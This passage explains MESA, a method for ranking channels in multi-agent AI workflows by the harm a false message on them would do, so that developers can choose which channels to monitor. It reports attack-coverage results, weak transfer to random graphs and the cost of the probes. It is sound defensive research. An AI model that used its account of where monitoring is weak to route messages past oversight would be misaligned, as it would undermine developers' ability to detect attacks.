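MESA (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) ranks channels by how much damage a false message on them would do, so that a developer can monitor the most important ones. It combines six measures of the graph with two probes, which remove a channel or blank out its messages during ordinary tasks and record the loss of accuracy. On customer-service tasks, the top 10% of channels in its ranking accounted for 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for channels picked at random.

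MESA's ranking carried over well when the researchers rebuilt the same workflows in LangGraph, a widely used framework. The correlation between its scores and attack success was 0.71 with one model and 0.86 with another. This doesn't show that the method works on new graphs, because the graphs were the same. On two random graphs of seven agents, the average correlation across five models was only 0.19, and for four of the models it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li, Domico and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to the many alternative routes in these graphs, which make the channels more interchangeable.

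MESA's graph measures need no test runs, but they are less effective than its probes. With the graph measures alone, the top 10% of channels covered 16.9% of successful attacks, barely more than a random choice. The probes provide most of the benefit, but they need a workflow whose channels last from one run to the next. Applying both probes to every channel in a seven-agent graph with 22 channels would take 880 runs on 20 tasks. That is practical for a short list of permitted graphs, but not if the system forms a new graph for every ticket.
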